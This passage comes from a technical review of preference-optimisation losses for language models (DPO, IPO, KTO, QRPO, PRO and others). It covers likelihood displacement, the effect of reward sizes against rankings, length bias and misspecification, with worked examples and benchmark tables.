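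Multiplying the probabilities of both completions by the same factor $M$ adds $\log M$ to both log-ratios, so the difference between them stays the same. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points this out for DPO and IPO, but it applies to every pairwise loss, including those that use exact reward differences. In the example, any policy that makes C 1.8 times as likely as A has the lowest possible loss, and C gains probability only if A's probability stays above 0.111.

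The loss also doesn't depend on how good B is. With B's reward at 0.693, the policy above scores 0.013 on the KL-regularised objective, well below the untrained model's 0.509. If B's reward were −5, the policy's average reward would be about −4.2, but its pairwise loss would still be the lowest possible.

Comparisons that connect all the completions would fix the level of their probabilities, because probabilities sum to one. Real datasets connect only a tiny fraction of the completions. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Two such answers could both become a billion times more or less likely, and the total probability of all other texts would barely change.

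A fall in the preferred completion's probability can be correct. At $\beta=0.1$, the target policy gives B a probability near zero, even though judges prefer B to A. Whether a fall is correct depends on which completions gain the probability.

### Likelihood displacement in trained models

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. The most thorough study, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers fall. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

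In their simplest experiment, each prompt asks the model whether it agrees with a statement, and the answer is one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during DPO training.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before | Lowest | Some tokens that gained |
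|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

The probability went to harmless variants of the preferred answer when the two answers had opposite meanings, but much of it went to an answer with the opposite meaning when the two were similar. Earlier papers had attributed the problem to long answers, multiple training examples, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning. The problem also occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, which rules out the first two explanations, and in models without the initial fine-tuning. It occurred in models trained with IPO as well, so a finite target for the margin doesn't prevent it.

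DPO can favour a token that is in neither completion because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector and each possible next token as another vector, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for mildness, and the preferred token is No at (2, 1), the rejected token is Never at (3, 0), and a third token is Yes at (−2, 1). A step of (−1, 1) then changes the score of No by −1, Never by −3 and Yes by +3. The score of No rises relative to that of Never, as the loss requires, but the score of Yes rises most. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which favours No, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

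For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\|h_w\|^2$$

Here $h_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all tokens of the preferred answer, and $h_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the preferred answers' log-probability fell more for sets with higher scores and rose for those with the lowest. The edit distance between the answers and the similarity of their final vectors did not predict the fall. CHES partly measures length, because nearly all of the internal vectors have positive inner products with one another, so a high score often means that the rejected answer is longer.

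### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled refusals as preferred. Since the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate dropped similarly on the test prompts.

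Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop in refusals. Random tie-breaking also means that many labels contained no information about safety. If two refusals are equally good, the correct margin is zero, but with one label per pair DPO keeps widening it. The drop therefore seems to come both from a margin that grows even when the labels are noise and from a loss that doesn't determine where the probability goes.

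Later papers mostly support the explanation by similarity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition under which training on similar answers makes the preferred one less likely. In its experiment, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a single training step. The preferred answer became more likely, as did paraphrases of it that were not in the data, while the probability of unrelated answers hardly changed. The paper suggests that the paraphrases could eventually take probability from the preferred answer, which would be harmless if they are equally good.

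Razin and colleagues note that direct preference learning often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in many of those cases. Displacement is likely to do more harm where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why several studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

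### Does DPO depend on a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO shares the target of the KL-regularised objective only under a hidden assumption: the target policy must make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Let $d_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$. At the target policy,

$$d_{\pi^*}=d_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

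so the assumption fails if the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough. In the running example, $d_{\pi^*}$ for C over A is $-0.916+1.504=0.588$. If $\beta$ is raised to 2, it is −0.164, and the target policy gives A a probability of 0.37 and C only 0.31.

The target policy does have this property, but the equivalence still holds. If C wins 81.8% of the labels, DPO's loss on the pair is lowest at a margin of 1.504. At $\beta=2$, the policy with A at 0.37 and C at 0.31 has that margin. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whatever the sign of $d_{\pi^*}$. To prove that the objectives differ, they start from the target policy, widen the margin slightly and show that the loss falls. They count only labels that favour the preferred answer, so their proof restates the known problem with one-sided labels, which arises whether or not the assumption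 holds.

Yang and colleagues also describe an "undesirable solution space", where the policy has improved on the reference but still makes the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. DPO's gradient weakens as the policy moves through this region, by an amount that depends on the starting point. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight on a pair starts at 0.5. When the two answers become equally likely, it has dropped to 0.38 if $d_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ was −5, and to 0.009 if it was −47.

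Values as large as 47 are common. On the pairs used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $d_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69, and the assumption failed for 45.5% of pairs. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of a misaligned reference policy. A simpler explanation is length, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. A good answer of 300 tokens will usually be less likely than a poor one of 100, and there is no reason to require the good answer to be more likely.

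Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a constant from the margin of each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is DPO's margin. This makes the policy favour the preferred answer more strongly. It does not fix the level, because the loss still depends on the policy only through $\Delta$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ in the example, the best margin for C over A rises to 2.204, and a policy with A at 0.05, B at 0.77 and C at 0.18 achieves it. C is again less likely than before training.

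The formula also can't work as printed for long answers. With Yang and colleagues' setting of $\gamma=0.25$ and two answers that each have probability $2^{-100}$, the constant is about $6\times10^{29}$, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled probability.

CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. These baselines look weak, since Kim and colleagues report scores about twice as high for both methods with the same starting model. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers, with CPO scoring between 24% and 28% and DPO between 15% and 17%. But DPO's penalty is meant to keep the model near the reference policy, even a bad one, and lowering $\beta$ would also have let DPO move further away.

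### Whether pointwise losses fix the level

A pointwise loss gives each completion its own target, so it should not have this problem. With the exact value of $\beta\log Z$ and data on only A and C, the targets are 0.25 for A and 0.45 for C. The probabilities sum to one, so B must have 0.30, which determines the whole policy.

However, the level is only as accurate as the constant. If the constant is 1.609 too high, both targets shrink by a factor of five, and the solution is the policy from the start of this section, which assigns probability 0.05 to A, 0.86 to B and 0.09 to C. Learning the constant, as DRO does, would not correct the error, because this dataset doesn't determine the constant's value.

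Even an exact constant determines only the total probability of the unseen completions. If B were two answers, one helpful and one harmful, either could have the whole 0.30. With real data, the unseen completions have nearly all the probability, so the main advantage of a pointwise loss is that it can stop the answers in the dataset from becoming too unlikely.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, tested this on Pythia-6.9B with the dialogue dataset HH. They used growing answer length as a sign that a model was drifting away from good answers. With DPO, answers grew much longer during training and the win rate fell substantially. KTO, which is pointwise, drifted less, but its average answer length still rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.64%. KTO is not the best test of the idea, because its loss has no finite target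 for an answer that everybody likes, but the result shows that scoring answers one at a time does not by itself prevent drift.

### Anchoring the probabilities in a pairwise loss

The simplest remedy is to add a term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals. The term also introduces a bias, because moving probability from an unseen answer to the chosen one always lowers the loss. Jiang and colleagues instead add a likelihood term on the data that trained the reference policy, which covers a much wider range of answers.

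*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (Tan, 2025) sets a finite target for the margin and a target of $-1/\alpha$ for the rejected answer's log-ratio. Together, these fix the chosen answer's log-ratio at $1/\beta-1/\alpha$, so the chosen answer becomes more likely only if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The targets are the same for all pairs, whatever their rewards. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting models were preferred to DPO's 56.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.7% for Llama-3-8B, but Tan does not report how the likelihoods changed.

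Guo and colleagues try to repair DPO's loss from within. They show that, with all preference probabilities known, it has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(\beta\ell_\pi(y_1)-\beta\ell_\pi(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

The score $s(y)$ is a completion's average win rate minus one half. The first term raises the probability of completions that win more often than they lose, and the second, a KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes, keeps implicit rewards close together. Guo and colleagues attribute the undetermined level to the second term, which DPO computes only over labelled completions. But a common factor in the probabilities also cancels in the first term, because the scores average to zero. The level becomes fixed only when the second term includes completions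 outside the dataset.

That term uses no labels, so it can include any completion, but summing over all of them is infeasible. Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) therefore treats all unlabelled completions as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled completions. For pairwise data, its version PRO-P acts as if every labelled completion had tied with this hyper response. Individual completions are so improbable that the hyper response's log-ratio is always close to zero. In effect, PRO-P adds a pull on each labelled completion's own log-ratio towards zero, with almost no extra computation.

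The table shows the result of each remedy in the example if judges compare only C and A, many times, and C wins 81.8% of the time.

| Added to DPO's loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the chosen answer, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of reference data, very small weight | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| PRO-P, very small weight on the hyper response | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
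| Target policy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The second and third rows are close to the target partly by luck, because B's reward lies almost halfway between those of A and C. If B's reward were −5, the target would give B about 0.001, but both remedies would leave it at about 0.3. Both remedies fill in the missing information by assuming that unseen answers are about average. Giving the hyper response more weight also shrinks the margin. If it has half the weight, C reaches only 0.30.

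On the dialogue data, PRO kept answer length and win rate stable throughout training. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, choosing the best $\beta$ for each method. NCA is another pointwise method, designed for scores.

| | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | ARC (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 61.8 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 55.4 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 58.6 | 26.4 |
| PRO-P | 20.2 | 61.3 | 29.0 |

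DPO beat both pointwise methods on AlpacaEval 2 and ARC's science questions but was far behind on following precise instructions. PRO-P was close to the best of the other methods, or ahead of it, on all three.

The general version of PRO has an extra setting, $\alpha$, for the strength of the second term, and results can be sensitive to it. When Guo and colleagues trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels but kept only 1% of the thumbs-up answers, the win rate was 5.6% at $\alpha=2.5$ and 57.2% at $\alpha=17.5$. Changing $\beta$ did not fix the low win rate.

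Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement, without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training with DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than the added likelihood term did. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. The drawback is that filtering discards most of the labels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

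## Whether reward sizes train better models than rankings

Reward sizes carry more information than rankings, so they should help training. But they could also hurt it, because the policy learns the scorer's errors, including those that don't change the ranking.

A clean test would train two models on the same completions, one with the scores and one with only the rankings, and keep everything else the same. Most published comparisons also change something else, for example by switching from a pairwise loss to a pointwise one or using a different learning rate.

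### QRPO against DPO, SimPO and REBEL

Matrenok and colleagues ran a very large comparison to test their own method, QRPO. One reward model, ArmoRM, supplied nearly all the training signals. GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback's original pairs, but most of the best models for that dataset trained on new completions that ArmoRM scored. QRPO converted ArmoRM's scores to quantiles, REBEL used the score differences, and DPO and SimPO used only which of two completions scored higher. QRPO trained on both completions of each pair, so all four methods used the same amount of text.

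Each method had nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ in each of six set-ups, which varied in whether the model was first fine-tuned on the better completions and whether the pairs came from the dataset or from the model itself. With two base models and two chat datasets, that makes 216 models per method. Each method also had nine models for LeetCode programming problems, for a total of 225.

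The table shows the best model for each method. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives the average percentage of tests that the Llama model's programs passed.

| | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
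| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO is first or joint first in every column, but reward sizes alone can't explain this. REBEL uses them too, and it beats DPO in only one column, by 0.1 points. It finishes 4 points behind DPO on LeetCode, where reward sizes should help because a program can pass 10% or 90% of its tests and a ranking doesn't record the difference. On the chat tasks, SimPO uses only rankings and is never more than 3 points behind QRPO.

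QRPO doesn't use reward sizes either, since it converts rewards to quantiles, which discard them. On Magpie-Air, with one reference answer per prompt, every quantile reward was 0 or 1, so the only reward information in the loss was whether a completion had scored at least as well as one other answer, which is a comparison. Training on UltraFeedback used three reference answers per prompt, which allows four reward values.

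The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used a $\beta$ of 0.0003, at which a completion should become more likely only if its reward is above 0.998. A completion with a reward of 1 therefore starts with an error of 0.002, and one with a reward of 0 starts with an error of −0.998. The initial push against a losing completion is about 400 times as strong as the push towards a winning one, so this model's success is better evidence for training away from poor answers than for matching reward values.

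Matrenok and colleagues also used ArmoRM to help choose which checkpoint to report and as one of the judges. By its uncorrected scores, a method trained on rankings comes first in all four chat settings, SimPO with Llama and DPO with Mistral. SimPO's lead over QRPO on Magpie-Air is within the error bars, though. REBEL comes last in all four settings. QRPO leads on ArmoRM's scores only with Llama, and only after a length correction that Matrenok and colleagues devised. AlpacaEval 2 has a different judge, so its results are better evidence for QRPO.

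REBEL's poor results may partly reflect coarse tuning. Its three values of $\beta$ were spaced a factor of 100 apart, while DPO's were spaced a factor of about three apart. Matrenok and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and their error bars cover only the randomness in evaluation. The LeetCode test set has about 110 problems, so QRPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO means it solved about three more. The comparison also leaves out methods that match distributions, such as EXO, and the other pointwise methods, DRO and KTO.

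### Length bias

Preference training often makes answers longer without making them better. Matrenok and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing the implicit reward of each trained model's answers with their length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards in the DPO and SimPO models, but the QRPO and REBEL models showed little sign of this. SimPO shortened answers on average, but its longer answers still had higher implicit rewards.

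Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training signal. ArmoRM's developers trained it not to favour length for its own sake, and turning its scores into rankings may bring that bias back. Suppose the longer answer scores 0.1 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 0.9 lower in the tenth. Longer and shorter answers then have the same average score, but the longer one is labelled as better in 90% of pairs.

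This could explain why REBEL differs from DPO, but it doesn't fit QRPO well. QRPO's rewards on Magpie-Air were also the results of single comparisons, so they should have brought back the bias. Matrenok and colleagues also observed that ArmoRM is more biased by length on answers unlike its training data.

A weak link between length and implicit reward doesn't guarantee short answers either. With Llama on UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval's length correction lowers QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, which suggests that the model wrote long answers. The same correction raises DPO's win rate from 34.3% to 39.4%.

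### Pairwise and pointwise losses on the same labels

QRPO's pointwise loss, rather than its use of reward sizes, might explain its lead. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairwise and four pointwise losses on the same binary preference pairs, so none of the losses could use reward sizes. Each loss was tried with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Arena-Hard and for a 3-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries.

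| | Type | Arena-Hard (%) | Summaries preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 | 87.2 |

On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70. The same was true for Mistral 7B on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. But the two types of loss performed almost equally on summaries, and results for the 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions were mixed. ORPO and ASFT replace the log-ratio with the log-odds of an answer, which made no consistent difference.

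Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the pattern by the model's limited capacity. A pointwise loss keeps raising the score of a chosen answer and lowering that of a rejected one, even when the model already ranks them correctly. This can change the average score of all answers to a prompt, which a pairwise loss ignores. They argue that these changes use up capacity the model needs for harder pairs. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard tasks neither type of loss helps much. The explanation fits the results and some small controlled experiments, but with so few tasks it is easy to label each one easy or hard after seeing its result.

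The missing partition function is another possible explanation. These pointwise losses use the same fixed threshold or targets for every prompt, so they push down the rejected answer even when both answers are excellent. QRPO's threshold is also the same for all prompts, but its rewards already measure each answer against the reference policy's other answers to that prompt. This difference could explain why QRPO did well and the losses here did poorly. A direct test would need a pointwise loss with a separate constant for each prompt, which Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't include.

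Their experiments also show that tuning $\beta$ can affect results more than the choice of loss. ASFT originally had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Tuning $\beta$ raised its win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, while the best and worst tuned losses differed by only 5.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, tuning raised ASFT's score by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5.

### Scores from human raters

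Wang and colleagues report much larger gains from scores when testing UNA, their pointwise method. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on several qualities. They combined the ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence into one score. One version of UNA used these scores, and another used only labels of 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse. The table gives results for three base models, with TruthfulQA first and IFEval second.

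| | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.2 / 13.2 | 39.7 / 27.5 | 52.2 / 42.3 |
| DPO | 53.5 / 19.6 | 40.4 / 28.3 | 51.8 / 40.2 |
| UNA with labels | 54.8 / 23.0 | 40.8 / 26.2 | 52.1 / 39.6 |
| UNA with scores | 60.5 / 35.1 | 45.7 / 29.8 | 64.4 / 53.5 |

Training on scores gave results up to 14 points higher here than training on labels, but the signal was not the only difference. Besides its higher learning rate, UNA with scores used a different $\beta$ from UNA with labels, and a squared error instead of a classification loss. On Gemma and Qwen, both DPO and UNA with labels ended within 3 points of the starting model, so those runs may have barely trained it.

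The starting models also matter, because they had learned to continue text but had not been fine-tuned on instructions. UNA omits the partition function, so training on scores works much like ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, which would itself improve an untuned model's IFEval score. Wang and colleagues didn't test ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

The benefit of scores also varied by benchmark. On AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B's result rose from 0.3% to 7.4% with labels and 8.8% with scores, so labels gave most of the gain. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training on scores raised Qwen's result from 29.5% to 34.6% but lowered Gemma's from 6.7% to 5.3%.

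### Adding reward sizes to the same pairs

Sun and colleagues come closest to the clean test. They treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, so the scores had no errors by definition. For each of 120,000 chat prompts, they sampled several answers from the starting model and paired the best with a random one. They then used the same reward model to evaluate the trained models. They chose this set-up because public benchmarks can fail to show real progress. In a preliminary run, the average reward score rose steadily while the score on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, fluctuated.

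DPO and RPO with the KL distance differ only in their target reward differences, so comparing them isolates the effect of reward sizes. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's answers to the starting model's, on new prompts from the same source. "Offline" means training on the pairs described above.

| | Signal | Llama 8B (%) | Llama 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | ranking | 70.5 | 81.7 |
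| SimPO, offline | ranking | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO, offline | good or bad | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO with KL distance, offline | reward difference | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO with squared distance, offline | reward difference | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO with KL distance, online | true rewards | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RPO with KL distance, online | learned rewards | 57.3 | 52.9 |

Reward sizes gave no clear benefit, even though the scores were perfect and came from the same judge that decided the result. At 8 billion parameters, DPO and RPO with the KL distance were within each other's margin of error. At 70 billion, DPO was 3 points ahead, with only one run of each. On AlpacaEval's prompts, which differ from the training prompts, RPO was slightly ahead on the smaller model and DPO on the larger one. Sun and colleagues nevertheless recommend RPO with the KL distance over the other offline losses.

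One reason may be that a model can learn about reward sizes from many labels. If one kind of answer wins nearly all its comparisons and another wins only slightly more than half, the model can learn the difference even if each pair has only one label. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed, since RPO's loss is almost the same as DPO's when $\eta$ is large.

The choice of distance mattered more than adding reward sizes. Switching from the KL distance to the squared distance lowered the win rate by 5.8 points on the smaller model and 6.6 on the larger. REBEL also uses the squared distance, so its weak results in Matrenok and colleagues' comparison fit this pattern. The squared distance gives the most weight to pairs with large reward differences, which may not be the most useful pairs. QRPO squares its errors too, but its rewards stay between 0 and 1, so none can be extreme.

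The source of the answers made a larger difference still. With four answers per prompt, the KL distance and true reward sizes, moving from offline to online training raised the win rate from 70.2% to 78.6% on the smaller model and from 77.1% to 85.7% on the larger. Three rounds of online training brought the larger model to 93.8% on AlpacaEval's prompts. Extra rounds had lowered REBEL's score on Arena-Hard, but that benchmark's judge was not the reward model used in training. In Sun and colleagues' runs, the same reward model supplied the training rewards and judged the results, so a model couldn't lose points by fitting it too closely.

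Online training against a reward model learned from the same pairs did far worse than DPO, even though the true judge was available to choose the best checkpoint. The learned model's errors outweighed any benefit from reward sizes or newly generated answers.

*Beyond RLHF* found the opposite in its summarisation experiments, where methods with a learned reward model beat DPO by more than 25 points. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that DPO did better when trained on completions scored by a reward model than on the original preference pairs. Differences in training data probably explain much of this conflict. Sun and colleagues trained DPO on pairs of the starting model's own answers, with labels that always agreed with the final judge, so DPO already had very good data. The summarisation datasets instead contain human choices between answers from various sources. A reward model lets the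 policy train on its own answers, and the benefit can outweigh the harm from the reward model's errors.

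## Limited data and limited models

The four losses have the same solution only if the policy can represent $\pi^*$ and the data connect all the completions. Neither condition holds for a real language model. When a policy can't match every completion, some errors remain, and the choice of loss and data determines which ones.

### A policy with one free parameter

Suppose the model in the running example can't distinguish A from C, so training always multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A then stays 2.5 times as likely as C, and training can change only B's share. The model therefore can't match the target policy, which makes C more likely and A less likely. The table shows the result of training with each loss, with $\beta=1$ and unlimited data. The last column gives the KL-regularised objective, which is 0.509 for the untrained model and 0.693 for the target policy.

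| Loss | Data | A | B | C | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | policy's own samples | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.516 |
| Forward KL | target policy's samples | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.509 |
| Reward values, exact constant | reference samples | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.516 |
| Reward differences, squared | pairs of reference samples | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.516 |
| DPO | pairs of reference samples | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.516 |
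| DPO | each pair equally often | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.506 |
| DPO | only B against A | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.494 |
| DPO | only B against C | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.419 |

The reverse KL makes B more likely because B's reward of 0.693 is higher than 0.430, the average reward for A and C in their fixed proportions. The forward KL leaves the model unchanged because the target policy gives B the same probability as the reference policy.

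The data matter more than the loss here. B usually beats A and usually loses to C, but the restricted policy gives B the same margin in both comparisons. DPO therefore fits a compromise, weighted by how often each comparison occurs. If judges compare B only with C, the worst answer's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though the labels are unlimited and follow the true rewards. Using exact reward differences would give the same policies in the last two rows.

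### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a general version of this result. With unlimited labels, DPO finds the implicit reward $\hat r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2} n(x,y_1,y_2)\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)\Big)$$

among those the policy can express, where $n$ is the number of times judges compare the pair. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts determine which policy counts as nearest.

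Their own example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, each with a probability of one third under the reference policy. The policy has one parameter, which raises the first answer's score as it lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO makes the first answer more likely and the second, the best one, less likely. At $\beta=1$, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Neither poor coverage nor unfinished training explains the failure, because the reference policy covers all three answers equally and training reaches the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

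Their correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$ to each completion's implicit reward and requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

on average over prompts. A reward that meets this condition has no first-order effect on the KL-regularised objective near the reference policy. So $\delta$ can account for the part of the preferences that the policy can't express, without affecting where the policy should go.

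In the running example, the condition sets $\delta$ for B to the average of its values for A and C, weighted 5 to 2. With $\delta$ at −0.430 for A, 0 for B and 1.074 for C, a policy margin of 0.263 for B fits both comparisons exactly. This is the reverse KL's solution, and any mixture of the two comparisons leads to it. But if judges compare B only with A, the solution is undetermined.

The proof applies only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. In practice, each labelled answer has its own $\delta$, and a penalty replaces the exact condition. Gopalan and colleagues note that a model usually has far more weights than the dataset has pairs. The gradients are then generally linearly independent, so only $\delta=0$ meets the condition exactly. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how much AuxDPO differs from DPO.

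Training on UltraFeedback raised Llama-3.1-8B's reported accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro's own questions narrowed the gap between DPO and AuxDPO, which reached 46.6% and 52.0%.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that there is also a trade-off between prompts. If the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the policy where it is poor without making it worse where it is ideal. This is because all margins are zero at the reference policy, and clear preferences push them away from zero on every prompt. But the ideal policy in the theorem need not be $\pi^*$. Under the KL-regularised objective, the reference policy is optimal for a prompt only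 if all the prompt's answers have equal rewards, and DPO with balanced labels would then not change it. The theorem is therefore mainly an objection to the target that these losses share.

### Limited reward models and limited policies

The older method trains a reward model and then a policy, and either stage can be limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this method RLHF and compares it with DPO, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It measures success by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

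| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent $\pi^*$? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both reach $\pi^*$ |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good |
| no | no, with the same limits | equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| no | no, with different limits | either can win |

An example with three answers shows how RLHF can outperform DPO when the policy is restricted. Two answers have reward 1 and the third has reward 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the third answer's probability must equal the geometric mean of the other two. The policy can therefore make the bad answer rare only by strongly favouring one good answer over the other. At $\beta=0.1$, always giving the same good answer scores 0.89 on the objective, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy. RLHF can learn to favour one good answer, but DPO can't,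 because judges are evenly split between the two and any margin between them increases the loss. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy for every value of $\beta$. If the reward model is restricted in this way instead of the policy, RLHF learns a constant reward and stays at the uniform policy, while DPO reaches the target.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder job than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A policy chooses one token at a time, and the target policy's probability for the next token is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(q/\beta)$, where

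$$q=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,\big|\,\text{the answer up to and including that token}\big]$$

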